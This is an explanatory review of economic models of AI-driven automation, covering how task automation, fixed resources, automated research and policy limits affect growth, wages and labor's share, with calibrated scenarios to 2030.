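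Korinek and Suh's paper has not appeared in a journal. Donghyun Suh's author page on RePEc, a database of economics research, lists it only in working paper series. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) relax the disputed assumption in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, where they keep σ at 0.5 but let the productivity of labor and of capital differ from task to task. They name Korinek and Suh's paper among the benchmarks for their extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In that scenario, growth reaches 15% a year and labor's share falls from 60% to 45%. Wages end up 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than they would have been without AI, and 34% higher in all other occupations. The model stops in 2030, largely because it leaves out rapid advances in robotics, so it does not show what wages would be in an economy where machines can do everything.

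## Which assumptions decide the results, and how have they been challenged?

The results so far assume that capital and labor are the only inputs, so machines can accumulate without any other input running short. Both papers also consider an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and reach seemingly opposed conclusions. Korinek and Suh find that growth stops, while Trammell and Korinek find that it can still be many times faster than today.

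### A fixed resource stops growth only if technology stands still

Let M be the amount of the resource and x the share of income that goes to its owners. Both papers use

Y = A F(K, L)^(1−x) M^x,

where F combines capital and labor. The form is Cobb-Douglas, so x is constant.

Korinek and Suh set x at 10% and hold A constant. Each additional machine has less of the resource to work with, so the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, even after full automation. When the return reaches the minimum savers require, 14% a year in the calibration, the capital stock stops growing. Automation continues, and b eventually exceeds K/(K+L), the point at which labor stops being scarce. This happens even if some tasks always need people, so an endless tail of complex tasks no longer protects wages. The wage ends up at 0.14, compared with 0.5 after full automation in the model without the resource.

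In their simulation, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25. These times depend heavily on how much of the resource there is. With one unit of the resource per worker and the parameters of the main simulations, capital would not level off until it reached about 118,000 units per worker. At an automation rate of 1% a year, labor would then stay scarce for centuries.

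Trammell and Korinek let A grow. In the long run capital and output grow at the same rate g, so if g_A is the growth rate of A,

g = g_A + (1−x)g, which gives g = g_A/x.

With x at 5%, output grows 20 times as fast as technology. Before automation, when capital earns a third of income, output grows only 1.5 times as fast as technology. The same formula gives Korinek and Suh's stagnation when technology does not improve (g_A = 0). If technology in their model improved by 1% a year, output would grow by 10% a year in the long run.

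However, growth approaches its long-run rate slowly. Suppose that x is 5%, technology improves by 1% a year, people save a constant fraction of output, and capital starts out growing by 6% a year. Capital growth eventually approaches 20% a year, but ignoring depreciation, it takes about 85 years to reach 10%.

Trammell and Korinek use current data to defend a low x. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and that share is not noticeably rising. People use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the earth's surface over the same period. If natural resources were a gross complement to everything else, their share of income would eventually rise toward 100% and they would limit output, but Trammell and Korinek do not expect this in the foreseeable future.

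The outlook for wages is worse than for growth. Once capital and labor are perfect substitutes, the wage is tied to the return on capital, which settles at the rate savers require. Technology that improves workers and machines equally therefore speeds up growth but leaves the wage stagnant. If only machines improve, each worker does the work of fewer and fewer machines, and the wage falls. Wages can rise in that case only if machines remain imperfect substitutes for people, with σ below 1/x (20 for a 5% resource share, 10 for a 10% share).

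Computer chips are scarce too, but firms can make more of them. Korinek and Suh consider a burst of progress that makes many tasks automatable before there are enough chips to do them. At first people keep doing these tasks, and their wages fall as chips accumulate and replace workers. Once no workers are left in those tasks, additional chips make workers in other tasks more valuable, and wages rise again.

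### Automated research can make growth explode

Both papers also ask what happens if capital can do research. Let c be the share of research tasks that capital can perform. Let h measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, so that if A is 1% higher, the same research effort makes it grow h percent more slowly. Then

growth rate of A ∝ K^c / A^h.

If σ = 1 and the workforce is constant, output is proportional to A K^b. With a constant saving rate, capital roughly keeps pace with output, so K is proportional to A^(1/(1−b)). Substituting this into the first expression gives

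growth rate of A ∝ A^(c/(1−b) − h).

If the exponent is positive, better technology makes technology improve faster, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II singularity. The condition for it is

c/(1−b) > h,

and the two papers reach it in different notation. Output cannot really become infinite, so the condition is better read as the point at which growth begins to accelerate on its own, until something outside the model stops it.

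Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that puts h at about 3. Explosive growth then requires capital's exponent, b, to exceed five sixths if half of research is automated, or two thirds if all of it is. If b is one third, roughly capital's current share of income, even fully automating research is not enough. If b is 1, automating any share of research is enough. A 5% resource share limits b to 0.95, and at that limit explosive growth requires the automated share of research, c, to exceed only 15%.

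Korinek and Suh's proposition sets σ = 1, although their main simulations use 0.5. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, so if b stays stuck below 1, human-only tasks eventually limit output and capital grows only as fast as A. The condition for an explosion then becomes c > h, which is impossible if h is 3. Partial automation of production can therefore cause an explosion by itself when σ = 1, but b has to keep rising when σ is below 1. Korinek and Suh also ran a simulation without restricting σ to 1, in which growth explodes shortly after year 10.

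Automated research can reverse the wage collapse if it makes workers as well as machines more productive, because wages after the collapse equal productivity, A, and rise with it. Korinek and Suh find this plausible, but they expect fixed resources to eventually limit both output and ideas. They do not model automated research and fixed resources together.

The value of h may also change when machines do the research. Trammell and Korinek cite Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that researchers' average ability fell as more people became researchers. Correcting for this lowers h to about 1.7. AI developers could avoid this decline by running many copies of their best system. For semiconductors, h may be as low as 0.2, and for AI software it appears to be below 1. If h were below 1 for the whole economy, automating research would be enough for explosive growth, even without further automation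 of production. But research may depend on experiments that have to follow one another, or on information that only real economic activity generates, in which case more computing power would help much less.

### Slower automation raises wages but gives up output

Society could reserve some jobs for people, such as priest, judge and lawmaker, even when machines can do them. Korinek and Suh calculate that a constant automation rate of (1−σ)G would maximize long-run wage growth. In their calibration, this rate is 9% a year.

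Korinek and Suh apply this rule to the scenario in which AGI arrives in 20 years. The government does not need to intervene until year 14, when about 12% of tasks still need people. It then lets that share shrink by 9% a year instead of falling to zero by year 20, so wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first but eventually reaches almost 100% of what full automation would have produced. The economy's growth rate still approaches 18%, as it would with full automation, but so slowly that output falls further and further behind.

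Labor's share of income still goes to zero under a policy that maximizes wage growth. By Korinek and Suh's formula, workers would keep 29% of income at an automation rate of 5%, but wages would grow more slowly. Limits on automation may also be hard to maintain. People may no longer accept human judges if AI judges prove fairer, and robots may become hard to tell from people.

In the basic model, every worker earns the same wage. Korinek and Suh also consider workers who differ in the most complex task they can perform. Once automation passes a worker's level, that worker earns only A. The rest earn more, because they are scarcer and have more capital to work with. If some people can do tasks of any complexity, an ever smaller group earns ever higher wages, while the wages of nearly everyone else collapse.

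Trammell and Korinek make a similar point by treating scarce skills like land. Automation can then lower the wages of people who cannot acquire those skills, even if total wages rise. But machines may replace highly skilled work first. In the studies they cite, AI has so far narrowed productivity differences in coding, customer service and writing, but widened them in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries.

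### New tasks can delay full automation

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that technology creates new tasks for people as well as automating old ones. In the shared production function, new tasks that only people can do lower b and make labor scarcer. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but offset only about half of it between 1987 and 2017. Korinek and colleagues use these estimates in their calibration.

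Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine small tasks that already existed. Trammell and Korinek give new tasks more weight. Many office jobs are specialized versions of what people might once have called a scribe or a philosopher, so forecasts based on today's list of tasks may badly underestimate how far away full automation is. But people have a finite set of abilities, and machines that have all of them will also be able to do any new task.

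That argument is convincing about what machines could do, but it doesn't establish how much they would cost. People could keep doing a new task for a long time if using machines for it were very expensive.

### Later models change the cost and supply of machines

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, drops the assumption that one unit of capital replaces one worker in every automated task. His model uses computing power instead of capital, and the amount needed to replace a worker differs from task to task. If a worker's most demanding task takes 100 units of computing power, the worker earns at most what those 100 units earn. Firms may never automate some work, perhaps in crafts or hospitality, because the economy can grow without more of it. But the people who do that work earn less than this maximum, since otherwise firms would automate it.

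As computing power grows, labor's share goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain, or about 10^28 for everyone alive. All the computers in the world can perform about 10^21, and a speculative long-run limit is 10^54. If AI needed as much computation as a brain, labor's share would be negligible at that limit, but computing power would first have to grow several millionfold to match all human brains, or several thousandfold if a brain performs only 10^15 operations a second.

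Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up below their level before AGI, by which he means their level in an economy that has no computing power and in which people do everything. This is consistent with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse, because in their model the wage rises above its level without automation, A, and then falls back to it. Total wages can still drop suddenly during Restrepo's transition if its speed depends on better software rather than more computing power. His result does not hold if production also needs other scarce resources.

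Automated research does not cause an explosion in Restrepo's model, because the model takes the growth rate of computing power as given. In the two earlier papers, higher output allows more investment in machines, which do more research. Restrepo's model lacks that feedback, and with h at 3, its output grows only a third faster than computing power.

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2026 to 2030 change other assumptions. In them, the amount of capital follows a fixed rule instead of a household's saving decisions, automation can create new tasks, and workers who lose their jobs may spend time unemployed while they look for new ones.

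| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

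In the extreme scenario, rising unemployment offsets most of the income gain from a higher average wage. Total labor income is only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher.

The average wage rises in all three scenarios because Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% increase in its rental price. By the model's approximate formula, average wages would fall if that response were below about 1.3% in the substantial scenario or 1% in the extreme one. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would produce a response smaller than 3%. They chose 3% because much of the new capital consists of computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and firms can build in a year or two. As in Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend on how quickly capital accumulates relative to the pace of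 automation.

Research matters little over these four years. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Korinek and colleagues consider this a likely lower bound, because in their model research doesn't lead to further automation.

Korinek and Suh's simulations set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.5. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use a lower value in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). With a lower σ, output is limited more by the remaining human tasks, the "weak links" in that paper's subtitle. If the human-only share of tasks falls by 1% a year and capital keeps pace, output grows by 2% a year with σ at 0.5 but only 1.25% with σ at 0.2.

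### Current data fit very different futures

In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek conclude that capital and labor are still gross complements. They base this on tests that William Nordhaus published in 2021, which showed that growth was not accelerating, information technology was not taking over the capital stock, and any increase in capital's share of income was modest and had other likely explanations. One of the two economists has since extended the tests to 2025, with the same result.

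This fits the task model but does not show that full automation is far off. In the model, capital and labor remain complements until the automation condition fails, so an economy shortly before the change would still show complementarity.

A year later, Korinek and colleagues found that AI's effects on the overall labor market were still relatively muted, although its use had grown rapidly. Their calibration implies that AI was involved in about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. If it cut the cost of that work by 30%, it would have raised economy-wide productivity by about 0.3%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. All three of their scenarios start from this point, and almost all of their divergence comes after 2027. Trammell and Korinek expect even less warning if automated research comes first, because AI could then improve rapidly before growth or labor's share changed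 much.
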